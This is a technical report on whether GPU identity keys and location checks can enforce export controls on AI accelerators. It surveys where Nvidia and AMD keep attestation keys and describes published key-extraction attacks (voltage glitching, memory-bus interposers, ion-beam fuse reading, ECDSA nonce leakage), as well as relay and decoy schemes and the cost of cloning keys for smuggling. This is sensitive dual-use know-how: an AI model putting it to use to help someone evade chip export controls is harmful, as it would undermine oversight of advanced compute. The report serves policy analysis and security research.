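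The sixth identity is in a TPM, which signs measurements of the operating system's startup programs and of some of the CPU's firmware settings. According to Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026), Nvidia certifies the key that signs attestations, through the facility that provisioned it. The TPM's manufacturer certifies a second key, the endorsement key, which can only decrypt and is used to prove possession of the TPM. The external roots of trust have attestation certificates only from Nvidia, according to its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

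An outside verifier sends its request to the BMC or the tray's operating system, not directly to the external roots of trust. The BMC collects the answers using SPDM, an industry protocol that components use to authenticate themselves and report measurements. This arrangement suits an administrator checking firmware, but it has two weaknesses for location checks.

The first is timing. When the BMC receives a request, it starts a task and returns an address where the verifier can check on progress and later collect the result. The delay a landmark measured would include the BMC's own work and the gaps between these checks. Together, these could easily take longer than the 26 milliseconds needed for a relay from Singapore to Shenzhen.

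The other weakness is how the verifier learns which component an eRoT protects. In Nvidia's example, the BMC names the component in a data field of its reply, separate from the signed measurements. A verifier who relies on that field is trusting the BMC, which the owner controls.

These six identities belong to a switch tray, so a compute tray or the board that holds eight H100 modules may have a different number. The forum thread shows that some H100 boards have their own eRoT, since it lists the chip first in the startup order "if present". That chip can attest itself and the contents of the GPU's flash memory through a management channel, without involving the GPU's main software. One accelerator can thus have two identities, one in the compute die and one in a separate chip on the board, and both can be used to sign statements about the GPU's firmware.

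Other parts of a server have identities too. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that CPU makers provide proof that a processor is authentic, and that motherboard makers do the same for parts such as the BMC. A server with eight H100s has at least eight GPU identities, plus those of its CPUs, network cards and management hardware.

An export scheme therefore has to specify which key it will accept. A registry entry for "the server" would be too vague, because several keys in the server could produce a valid signature without involving a GPU. Checking that the certificate chain leads back to Nvidia isn't enough either, because the chains for the switch tray's eRoTs and TPM do too. The verifier has to confirm that the certificate belongs to a GPU, and that it is the one in the registry. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, which would accept a TPM, doesn't specify this. For Hopper and Blackwell, the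 better choice is the key Nvidia has already put in the GPU.

### Caliptra and other makers

Some designs let parties other than the chip maker issue certificates. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their chips. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, uses Caliptra as an example in a draft specification for giving one device several identities.

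A Caliptra device derives an initial identity key from a secret it holds, and the manufacturer can issue a certificate for that key. When the device arrives, the buyer can program a random value, called field entropy, into its fuses. The device combines this value with the original secret to derive a second, local identity key. Someone who extracted the original secret during shipping still couldn't calculate the local key.

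This protects an honest buyer from a dishonest supplier, but it doesn't protect a regulator from a smuggler, because the smuggler is the buyer and would normally program the field entropy. The local key would help a regulator only if someone else chose the field entropy and kept it secret from the buyer, and even then the buyer might be able to extract it from the fuses.

The draft lets the manufacturer, the data-centre operator and a tenant each issue a certificate for the same device, and a verifier can choose which one to see. A regulator couldn't rely on a certificate from an operator it was investigating, but it could insist on the manufacturer's. The regulator could also issue its own, for example after inspecting an accelerator at its declared address. That certificate would show that the key was there on the day of the inspection, but later pings would be needed to show that it had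 stayed there.

To issue such a certificate safely, the regulator must know that the key is in the device. SPDM already has a command that lets a device request a certificate, but the request is signed only with the key that needs the certificate. An owner could therefore generate a key on an ordinary computer and present it as an accelerator's. The draft prevents this by having the device also sign the request with an attestation key that already has a trusted certificate, and include a fresh nonce.

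The specification is unfinished. Its sections on discovering a device's keys and installing certificates are still placeholders, and it leaves revocation to other documents. Its contributors include engineers from AMD, Google, Broadcom and Nvidia, but that doesn't show where any particular product keeps its keys. A verifier needs separate evidence for AMD's Instinct accelerators and EPYC server processors, and for Google's servers for its TPU accelerators, and shouldn't assume that they follow Nvidia's layout.

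### The identities side by side

| Component | Where the key is | Who issues the certificate | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | Fuses in the compute die | Nvidia | The nonce, GPU firmware and security settings |
| Blackwell GPU | Fused onto the GPU; the white paper doesn't specify which die | Nvidia | The same claims as for Hopper |
| Vera Rubin GPU | On the device; exact place not specified in the support statement | Nvidia | Measurements of the running GPU |
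| eRoT on an H100 board, if present | A separate chip on the board | Nvidia | Its own firmware and the contents of the GPU's flash memory |
| eRoTs in a GB200 switch tray | Separate chips for the BMC, FPGA, CPU firmware and NVSwitches | Nvidia only | Both stored copies of the component's firmware, and the eRoT's own |
| TPM in a GB200 switch tray | The TPM | Nvidia for the attestation key, the TPM's maker for the endorsement key | Startup programs and some firmware settings |
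| ConnectX-8 or BlueField-3 network card | On the card | Nvidia; customers can add their own | The card's hardware configuration and firmware |
| Chip with Caliptra | In the chip that contains Caliptra | The manufacturer, operator or tenant | Depends on which key the issuer certified |

The signature is tied to the hardware that does the calculations only in the GPU rows and in a Caliptra row where the chip is itself an accelerator.

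### Which identity does tracking software read?

Nvidia already has software that reports on GPUs in the field, and it doesn't always use the key in the GPU. In 2025, the company presented this software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service to help data centres monitor the health of their GPUs, and stressed that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology. The service became generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026).

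On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the US, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Nvidia says this will let customers verify the identity and location of their hardware for audits by BIS. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

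To use the service, a customer installs a software agent on each server and enrols it with a token from Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, once a day or on demand, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's verification service, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The GPU signs the measurements with its own key, and this signature proves the identity in the report.

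Fleet Intelligence does not run this check on Hopper GPUs. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the agent's installation guide for some versions of Linux, states that the agent supports Hopper but offers attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. The limitation is in Fleet Intelligence, since Nvidia's own development kit can collect signed evidence from the H100, a Hopper GPU.

For a Hopper GPU, the service has to rely on details that the agent reads from the machine. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the GPU's serial number and unique ID, an ID for the server, and the server's public IP address, among other details. These help manage a fleet if its owner is honest, but they are only text, and the agent runs on a computer that the owner controls. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can audit it, but a dishonest owner could also study it and write a version that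 reports whatever he likes. A decoy could imitate a Hopper GPU this way without an identity key, so protecting the real GPU's key would not prevent the attack.

The location data can be faked on every generation. The service displays a public IP address and a "compute zone" for each server. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the agent supplies the compute zone label, and the server appears as "Unassigned" if the agent sends none. Nvidia's *Usage* shows that the operator sets the label with an optional setting at enrolment. An IP address is harder to fake than a label, but an owner can route traffic through another country so that the connection appears to come from there.

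A daily check can establish that a particular Blackwell GPU signed a fresh nonce, but the only evidence of the GPU's location is the operator's word and network address. Unless someone also measured how long the answers took, the owner of a Blackwell GPU in Shenzhen could use a server in Malaysia to receive each day's challenge and relay it to the GPU.

The requirement also depends on who the customer is. In the Super Micro case, the company in Southeast Asia had supposedly bought its servers for its own use. Nvidia's rule, as announced, wouldn't cover such a buyer because it isn't a neocloud.

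Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites after shipment. Those visits could fill some of the software's gaps, especially for Hopper, if inspectors request a signed report from each GPU, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

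## Can a key inside the compute die be copied?

Because the identity key is inside the GPU, a smuggler who wants to leave a decoy in Malaysia that works on its own has to copy the key. Researchers have copied comparable keys from AMD and Intel server processors within hours, using less than $1,000 of equipment. Nobody appears to have published the same result for a data-centre GPU. The AMD attack is the more worrying precedent because it exploited a startup check much like the H100's own, whereas the Intel attack relied on memory traffic that an H100 keeps inside its package.

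### How a die stores a secret

Chip makers usually store keys in fuses, with one bit in each. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, describe several kinds, and some are much easier to read than others:

- A laser fuse is a metal link on the top layer of the die, which the factory cuts or leaves whole before packaging. An ordinary optical microscope is enough to read it.
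- An electrical fuse is a narrow strip that a strong current has melted or damaged. An electron microscope shows the damage once someone has removed the layers above it.
- An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage breaks a conducting path through it. In modern chips the insulating layer can be as thin as a nanometre, and the break is too small for a scanning electron microscope to show.

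Nvidia has said that the key in its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs is stored in fuses, but it apparently has not said which kind.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need to store the key. It is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing differences in its chip. A common type uses a small block of memory. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on slight imbalances between its transistors, and most cells settle the same way every time.

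A key has to be exactly right, so the chip needs a way to correct the few cells that change. At the factory it reads the pattern R, picks a random codeword C from an error-correcting code, and stores

W = R ⊕ C,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. At a later startup the chip reads a slightly different pattern, R′, and calculates

R′ ⊕ W = C ⊕ (R ⊕ R′).

This is the codeword with a few wrong bits. The chip corrects them to get C, combines C with W to get R, and computes the key from R. W can be stored in ordinary memory because, with a well-chosen code, it reveals too little about R for an attacker to work out the key.

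A thief who photographs a switched-off chip with a PUF finds no key. The word "unclonable" is misleading, though. It means that nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same imbalances. The key that the chip derives from them is a number like any other, and anyone who catches it in use can copy it. (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) does without a key and instead identifies a GPU by the timing of its memory.)

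However the key is stored, an attacker can either read the stored bits or capture the key while the chip is using it, which is usually cheaper.

### Disturbing the security processor

AMD builds a small second processor, the AMD Secure Processor, into the same silicon as its main cores. It starts first, checks the firmware, and manages the keys used to sign attestations. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes an attack on it in three generations of Epyc server processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3.

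The researchers connected a microcontroller to the motherboard and used it to briefly lower the secure processor's supply voltage, which can cause errors, while the processor's permanent startup code was checking a public key. Usually the startup failed, and the microcontroller reset the machine and tried again. Occasionally the check passed when it should have failed, and the secure processor ran the researchers' firmware instead of AMD's.

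With the best settings, roughly one attempt in 500 to 800 worked. An attempt took about three seconds, so the average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Finding those settings took longer, but the team prepared its Zen 3 system in under four hours. The microcontroller and flash programmer cost about $42 together. The processor still worked after the attack.

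The firmware recovered the secrets from which each chip derives its endorsement keys, which it uses to sign attestations. As proof, the researchers signed the title of their paper with these keys and published the signatures, which anyone could check against public keys from AMD's server. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to give an official statement.

Two years later, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, used the same technique on Ryzen desktop and laptop processors, which run a TPM as firmware on the secure processor. With about $195 of equipment and two to three hours per device, the team recovered a secret unique to the chip and used it to decrypt everything the TPM had stored. Repeating the decryption on the same machine took 15 minutes. They reported the problem to AMD but concluded that only changes to the hardware or the permanent startup code could stop the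 attack. A location scheme that accepted signatures from this kind of TPM would rely on a key that a competent technician could copy in an afternoon.

An attacker who can run code on a security processor can't always read its keys. Buhren and Krachenfels could not read the root key that protects Zen 3's firmware, because it stays in a part of the cryptographic hardware that software can use but not inspect. They had the hardware decrypt with it instead. Jacob and colleagues found a design oversight in Zen 2 and older chips that exposed such hidden keys one byte at a time. AMD fixed it in Zen 3, but Jacob and colleagues needed only the output of the first calculation with the hidden key.

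An attacker who could use a GPU's identity key without reading it would get valid signatures only while he had the GPU. He could run a relay but not make a clone, unless he could make the identity key certify a key pair he had generated. He could then install that pair in a decoy and would no longer need the GPU.

### Leakage during signing

Signing can reveal a key without any fault. In ECDSA, the standard signature scheme for keys of the form Q = d × G, the device picks a fresh secret number k for every signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The device gets r from k × G, and calculates

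s = (h + r × d)/k mod n,

where h is the digest of the message and n is a published constant. Anyone who learns k for just one signature can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = (s × k − h)/r mod n.

Even partial information about k can expose the key. If signing time, power use or radio emissions depend slightly on k, an attacker can combine small clues from many signatures. Jacob and colleagues summarise a study by Moghimi's team, which found that signing times depended on secret values in an Intel firmware TPM and a separate STMicroelectronics TPM chip. Both companies fixed the leaks with firmware updates.

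This attack doesn't require opening the package, and a GPU's owner can request as many signatures as they like. The H100 signs reports with a replaceable attestation key instead of its fused key, so a leak during ordinary reports would expose only the attestation key.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the H100 from the IBM and Ohio State team, reports that the timing of some transfers between CPU and GPU depends on their size. An eavesdropper could use that timing to infer how much data is moving. This leak has no known connection to the identity key.

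### Reading the silicon

The RP2350 is a cheap microcontroller that Raspberry Pi, a British computer maker, sells for use in other products. In 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from the chip's antifuses. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* explains that all chips have vulnerabilities, that most makers prefer not to discuss them, and that the company offered the prize to find its own early. Nobody won within the first month, so Raspberry Pi extended the deadline.

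Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) describe one successful approach in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, a white paper from the security company IOActive. They removed the package and the wiring layers above the antifuses, then scanned the exposed area with a focused ion beam. The beam deposits electric charge, which drains through antifuses the owner has set but builds up at the others, so the 1s look bright and the 0s dark in the resulting image.

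The simple version of the method shows only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is a 1. An attacker can read the key directly if the neighbouring row is blank. If it isn't, the result only narrows down the possible keys.

An ion-beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory will rent one for about $200 an hour, or $365 with an operator. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that developing the method on spare chips takes one to two weeks, and that each target then takes one to two days. Previously, reading antifuses of this type by microscope required slicing through them. One commercial laboratory quoted over $3,000 per specimen for this, so reading a 256-bit key would have cost more than half a million dollars.

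Synopsys, which designed the memory, had advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack. The claim was reasonable given the methods people had tried, but a new method showed it was wrong.

The ion beam is little use for cloning because it destroys the chip whose key it reads. But a smuggler could still use it to extract a secret that all chips of one model share, such as a key that encrypts their firmware. He could then decrypt the firmware and look for flaws in it.

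Lasers are less destructive. Infrared light passes through silicon, so a researcher can observe transistors from the back of the die while the chip is running. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels et al., 2021) shows how to automate the hard part, which is finding the key among millions of transistors. The researchers trained software on a chip whose key they knew, then used it to predict the keys of other chips of the same design. Most of the effort therefore goes into the first chip, and each later chip needs only preparation and measurement. They used a Hamamatsu PHEMOS, a specialist microscope that chip makers use to diagnose faults.

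### Watching the memory bus

Intel, unlike AMD, signs attestations with a small protected program that runs on the processor's main cores. The program's working data can pass through the server's ordinary memory modules. The processor encrypts the data before sending it out, but in recent server chips the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the connection between the processor and memory can't decrypt the traffic but can recognise repeats.

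In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that this is enough to steal a key. They built an interposer, a board that sits between the processor and a memory module, and recorded the traffic while Intel's software signed. From a single signature, they worked out which table entries the software had fetched, and used those entries to recover the key. The equipment cost under $1,000 second-hand, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work.

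Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that certifies a processor's other attestation keys from a fully updated fifth-generation Xeon. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says this takes about 15 minutes and that a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a customer's protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key.

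Intel (2025) replied that its protections don't cover physical attacks of this type, as it had already said of WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on older memory. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update could change the encryption hardware in existing processors.

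The attack also defeated a check on Nvidia GPUs, without compromising any Nvidia key. A customer who rents a protected GPU relies on the CPU's attestation to confirm that the software communicating with the GPU can be trusted. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could forge that attestation. They then presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran the customer's work without any protection.

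This was a cuckoo attack and did not copy the GPU's key. It would not weaken a check in which a landmark challenges the GPU's own key and times the answer, but it would defeat a scheme that relied on the CPU to confirm which GPU is in the server.

Since the disclosure, some services that depend on these processors have started to check that the hardware is in a trusted data centre, or to accept only CPUs on a list of those known to be in one. Chip tracking can't rely on location to show that a key is safe, because it uses the key to establish the location.

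### Four extractions compared

| | Buhren and Krachenfels | Jacob and colleagues | Zonenberg and colleagues | Chuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Target | AMD Epyc, Zen 1 to 3 | AMD Ryzen, Zen 2 and 3 | Raspberry Pi RP2350 | Intel Xeon, fifth generation |
| Access | Motherboard | Motherboard | Bare die | Memory slot, plus control of the operating system |
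| Equipment | Microcontroller, about $42 | Microcontroller and probes, about $195 | Ion beam, from about $200 an hour | Interposer and used logic analyser, under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 4 hours to prepare, then minutes | 2 to 3 hours | 1 to 2 weeks, then 1 to 2 days per chip | About 15 minutes |
| Recovered | Secrets behind the endorsement keys | Chip-unique secret and all TPM contents | Antifuse contents | Key that certifies attestation keys |
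| Does the chip survive? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The times aren't fully comparable, because they leave out the months of research behind each method.

### Would any of this work on an H100?

Some advocates of location verification call the key in the processor "unextractable", but Nvidia doesn't go that far. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among those the design should resist, giving the example of an interposer on the connection between CPU and GPU or on a memory bus. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but don't draw a precise line between the two, so it's unclear whether a voltage fault attack using $42 of parts counts as basic.

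Nvidia also designed these protections for customers who rent GPUs, and they apply when the GPU runs in confidential mode. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control-register addresses from the host, they got non-zero values from only 0.02 per cent of them in confidential mode, compared with 7.94 per cent with the mode off. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the mode also disables a debugging port. A smuggler runs the GPU himself, so he can leave confidential mode off. None of the registers he could then read is known to expose the identity key, but he can explore more of the chip than a malicious cloud administrator can.

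The memory-bus attack is the least likely to work on a GPU. An H100's memory stacks are inside the package, so there is no slot for an interposer, and small processors in the compute die handle the identity key. Both companies' keys start from secrets in the die. The main practical difference is that Intel's software signs with data that can leave the processor, while the GPU's fused key should never have to leave the die.

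Attackers can reach some GPU memory without opening the hardware. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, to gain access to any program's data on a desktop or workstation GPU. In a test on an encryption library, the attack recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Those keys belonged to a program that had stored them in the GPU's main memory. The attack would threaten the identity key only if Nvidia's firmware stored that key, or something derived from it, there too.

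Voltage faults are the most plausible way to copy the key. The H100 module has its own power circuits, which an owner can reach without opening the package. Like AMD's secure processor, the GPU's Foundation Security Processor starts from permanent code that checks the signature on its firmware. If a fault made this code accept altered firmware, Nvidia couldn't fix the code with an update.

The H100 may be harder to attack than an Epyc. Buhren and Krachenfels cite a 2020 patent application from Nvidia for a circuit that detects sudden voltage changes in one part of a chip from another part. If Nvidia built that circuit into the H100, it would be aimed at this attack. Intel has added detectors to its own security processor. But the RP2350 has dedicated protection against faults, and the paper *Security through Transparency* reports five attacks that broke its startup checks anyway, using voltage,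 electromagnetic pulses and lasers.

Opening the package is harder on an accelerator than on the RP2350 microcontroller. Gu and colleagues write that modern GPUs have dense connections and protective layers, so opening one carries a high risk of destroying the silicon. The H100's die is also about 150 times the area of the RP2350's and is made with a much more advanced process than the RP2350's 40-nanometre one. An attacker would have to search a larger area for the fuses and then image smaller features.

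These obstacles hinder an ion beam more than a laser. Large processors usually sit face down in the package, with the back of the silicon towards the cooler, and engineers developed laser probing for processors mounted this way. But smaller transistors blur together under infrared light, so success on older chips doesn't show that laser probing would work on an H100.

The lack of a published extraction is only weak evidence that the key is safe. Antifuses were also considered secure until someone examined them with the right instrument. Much academic work on the H100 doesn't look for a way to extract the key. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses the GPU's attestation to certify properties of AI models, assumes the hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, including swapped GPUs. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that involve opening the chip package. H100s are also expensive to break,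 and a smuggler who found a method would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

### One chip or a whole model line?

Because every H100 has its own key, only the method of copying carries over from one to the next. Suppose that developing it costs F and applying it to one GPU costs c. The cost of copying N keys is then

F + Nc,

or F/N + c for each GPU. The per-chip cost c includes the risk of breaking the accelerator. If the work costs w, the chance of ruining the GPU is p and the GPU is worth V, then

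c = w + pV.

The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works, with V set at $30,000. They are not estimates for any real GPU.

| Illustrative attack | F | w | p | c | Cost per GPU, N = 100 | Cost per GPU, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault, repeated on each GPU | $2 million | $500 | 5% | $2,000 | $22,000 | $2,200 |
| Flaw in permanent code, usable from software | $5 million | $20 | 0 | $20 | $50,020 | $520 |
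| Ion-beam reading | $3 million | $10,000 | 100% | $40,000 | $70,000 | $40,300 |

At 100 GPUs, the voltage fault is the cheapest attack, though even that might not be worth the trouble. Above about 1,500 GPUs, exploiting the software flaw becomes cheaper because repeating it costs almost nothing. The ion beam is never worthwhile, because extracting each key costs more than the accelerator it came from.

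In the Super Micro case, $510 million worth of servers were allegedly diverted. If each server had cost $300,000 and held eight GPUs, that would be 1,700 servers and 13,600 GPUs. A smuggling operation of that size could afford to copy all their keys, which would cost $29.2 million (5.7 per cent of the hardware's price) with the illustrative voltage fault, or $5.3 million (1 per cent) with the software flaw.

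Labour might limit the smuggler more than money. Fifty technicians would need about 20 weeks to extract the keys from 13,600 GPUs at three hours each, the slower end of what Jacob and colleagues achieved on Ryzens. The smuggler could extract the keys in Shenzhen and send them back to Malaysia over the internet, but the GPUs would miss their pings until the keys arrived.

AMD's first Zen processors show how c can fall close to zero. Their permanent startup code contains a flaw that lets attackers run their own code on the secure processor without a voltage fault. They only have to change the contents of a flash chip on the motherboard, which software with administrator rights can do on some machines. AMD corrected the flaw in later designs but can't fix it in chips already sold. Each processor still has its own secret, but the flaw in effect exposes the whole line to attack.

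A factory leak of the key Nvidia uses to sign device certificates would be worse still. The thief could generate identity keys on an ordinary computer and certify them as GPU keys without ever handling a GPU. A registry can guard against this by recording each GPU's public key at manufacture. The thief could then certify a new key under an old GPU's serial number, but it wouldn't match the key in the registry.

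### What re-keying and revocation can repair

The right repair depends on which secret got out:

| What leaked | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An attestation key tied to one firmware version | Update the firmware and refuse reports from older versions | Owners who delay the update fail the check |
| The fused identity key of one GPU | Revoke its certificate | Someone has to discover the leak first |
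| Many identity keys, through a flaw in permanent code | New silicon | Existing GPUs stay vulnerable |
| A key that signs device certificates | Revoke it and issue new certificates for the GPUs' existing keys | Verifiers must reject everything that the old key signed |

AMD's experience shows how re-keying can fail. Its original endorsement key was fixed for the life of the chip, and nobody could revoke it. AMD then introduced a versioned key, which changes when the firmware's security version changes. The chip starts from the secret for the highest possible version, 255, and applies a one-way function H to get each lower one:

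s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on.

Firmware at version 3 receives s₃, from which it can calculate s₂ and s₁ but not s₄. A stolen s₃ is therefore no longer useful once verifiers require version 4. The real scheme chains several version numbers together in this way. Buhren and Krachenfels bypassed this protection by labelling their own firmware as version 255. The chip gave them the highest secret in the chain, from which they could calculate the key for every version that AMD would ever release.

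They suggested deriving the key from a digest of the firmware instead of its version number, as DICE does. Altered firmware would then receive a different secret from the genuine firmware. The H100's attestation key already seems to be derived this way. An attacker who got altered firmware past the startup check would get an attestation key for that firmware, and a verifier would see that the measurements were wrong. The defence holds only if the permanent code still measures the firmware correctly after the fault and the altered firmware can't access the fused key.

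Once someone has extracted the fused key, no update can make it secret again. A maker could include spare fuses for a second identity key, but it would then have to decide which device should get the new certificate. The GPU in Shenzhen and the decoy in Malaysia hold the same old key, so either can sign the request for a new certificate, and the decoy is at the address where the GPU is supposed to be. To be sure of certifying the GPU, Nvidia or the regulator would have to send someone to see it.

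If a flaw exposed the keys in every H100, revoking all their certificates would make honest owners fail verification along with smugglers, and the smuggled GPUs would still work. A regulator would probably do better to keep the certificates, treat a successful ping from an H100 as weaker evidence, and shift more of its inspections to sites that declare H100s.

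## Which die holds the identity when a package contains several?

An H100's identity key is inside its only compute die. Newer accelerators combine several dies in one package, so the key could be in a die that does only some of the computation, or none of it. A smuggler who could separate that die from the others could leave it in Malaysia and ship the rest to Shenzhen. Nobody appears to have published a way to separate the dies that leaves the compute dies working. But some designs would let a package pass a ping with its compute dies missing, and neither Nvidia nor AMD has published enough to show whether its own designs would allow this.

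### What is in the package

Companies split a processor into several dies mainly because chip-printing equipment limits the size of a single die, smaller dies have fewer defects, and one die can be reused in several products (Arm, 2025). A chiplet is a die designed to work with others in a package. Chiplets often sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board.

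| Accelerator | Compute dies | Input/output (I/O) dies | Memory stacks | Arrangement | Published location of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | 2 | None; the compute dies do this work | 8 | Side by side, with a link of 10 terabytes per second | On the GPU, die not specified |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | Smaller separate dies | 8 | Side by side | On the device, die not specified |
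| AMD MI300X | 8 | 4 | 8 | Compute dies on top of I/O dies | None known |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 2 | 8 | Compute dies on top of I/O dies | None known |

The MI300X's I/O dies carry traffic between the compute dies, the memory and the rest of the server. If AMD put the identity key in one of them, the key would be on a die that does none of the AI arithmetic. AMD does not appear to have said publicly where the key is, or whether each die has its own.

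For Blackwell, the "on-die" root of trust that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe could be in either compute die. They explain that Nvidia's driver opens a single session with "the firmware running in the GPU", which suggests that software treats the two dies as one device. This could be true whether one die or both held a key. If both dies had certified keys, a registry would have to record them as a pair, because otherwise an owner could register one and keep the other as a spare identity.

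The phrase "on-die" dates from when a package held one die, so it was enough to identify where the key was kept. *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes a vendor's security products, points out that older designs treated the die as the container for everything that needed protection. With several dies, a designer has to decide which to trust and how they should check one another.

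### What the chiplet standards cover

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for links between dies. *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2024), a talk by the UCIe consortium's chairman, describes how software can send periodic check data over a link, count the errors on each lane, and switch off a lane that has failed. These tests don't involve keys, so they can detect faults but not an impostor die. AMD and Nvidia both belong to the consortium, but they also have their own die-to-die links, so their membership doesn't show whether their accelerators use UCIe.

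The consortium has also addressed security. The UCIe Consortium's *Software Manageability & Security* (2023), a conference tutorial, sets out these requirements:

- One "anchor" die contains the main root of trust, which measures and attests the other chiplets.
- Every other die has a lighter root of trust to manage its local keys and enforce security policies.
- No secret key crosses from one die to another unencrypted.

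The ban on unencrypted keys matters because opening a package exposes the links between dies even when the dies stay covered. An attacker could then clone an unencrypted key by tapping a link it crosses, without removing the dies.

UCIe 2.0 added a "management director", which discovers and configures the chiplets. According to the UCIe Consortium, it also acts as the root of trust for managing them. The standard doesn't cover package design or the functions of each chiplet, as BTW Media points out, so a package can comply without giving a remote verifier any evidence about its compute dies.

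Arm's specification comes closer to what a verifier needs. It designates one security processor as the root of trust for the whole system, with secondary ones on other dies, and requires every chiplet to have a unique identity. It leaves the protocol between the security processors to the designer. It is written for systems built around Arm's CPU architecture, although the Open Compute Project (2025) has announced a vendor-neutral version. Neither version is evidence of how Blackwell or the MI300X handles identity.

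Two other standards provide parts a designer could use. SPDM, from the industry body DMTF, is the protocol a server's BMC uses to query other components. It also lets two components set up an encrypted session, and it can work between dies. Caliptra provides the root of trust. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the rest of the chip submits measurements of its code and configuration, and Caliptra signs them. A Caliptra signature is therefore evidence about a separate compute die only if the firmware has submitted a measurement of that die. Caliptra can also sign for an SPDM program running elsewhere in the chip.

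### Three ways to arrange the keys

A designer could put the only identity key in one die, put a key in every die, or give the package one identity with a list of its dies. The table shows what a remote verifier would learn in each case if something happened to a compute die.

| Compute die | One identity die | A key in every die, with mutual authentication | One identity with a list of dies |
|---|---|---|---|
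| Absent | Nothing, unless the firmware checks for it | Authentication fails; the verifier learns this if the signed report includes it | The report shows which die is missing |
| Dead | Nothing, unless the firmware checks for it | The same, but only if the die's key circuit has failed too | The same, but only if the die's key circuit has failed too |
| Replaced | Nothing, unless the firmware checks its identity | Nothing, if the replacement is genuine | The report shows the wrong die |

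If one die holds the identity, a valid signature shows that this die works and which firmware it measured. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) proposed in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* to put the root of trust in an interposer beneath the chiplets, which would contain transistors as well as wiring. They wanted to build secure systems from chiplets that the designer doesn't trust. When used for tracking, this layout would make the identity harder to leave behind, because a smuggler would have to lift every compute die off the interposer. The layout alone wouldn't show a verifier whether the compute dies were there.

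If every die has a key, the dies can authenticate each other at startup. The identity die and a compute die could use SPDM to challenge each other, then agree on a temporary key and encrypt their link. This shows that both dies are genuine, but not that they left the factory together, because a compute die from another package of the same model would also have a valid certificate. Synopsys sells a system that could detect a swapped die, in which each chiplet has a PUF-based key known only within its own package. A die from another package would not have the right key. The remote verifier wouldn't have it either, so it would have to rely on the identity die's report.

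Two dies that authenticate each other can be in different packages. Das Sharma describes retimers, which can extend a UCIe link over optical cable to another part of a rack.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Cyber Threats Multiply With Commercial Chiplets* warns that a root of trust takes up significant area and power, which a small die may not justify. This objection to putting a key in every die is weaker for accelerators, because their compute dies are large. *AuthenTree* (2025) describes a scheme that shares the checking among several chiplets, so that a single compromised one can't approve an impostor. The scheme adds as little as 0.48 per cent to the area, and authentication took less than a microsecond in all five test designs.

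A list of dies gives the verifier the most information. At final assembly, the maker reads a public key from each die and records the list with the package's identity. At every startup, the identity die challenges each die on the list and puts the results in its signed report.

A stricter version makes the identity depend on the list. The identity die calculates

L = H(K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ)

s = F(s₀, L)

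where s₀ is its own secret and H and F are a digest and a one-way function, as in DICE. It then generates its attestation key from s. If one die changes, the key changes too, and the old certificate no longer fits. The Open Compute Project, in its draft on device identities, calls this "deactivation" and distinguishes it from revocation, because the certificate works again if the original input returns.

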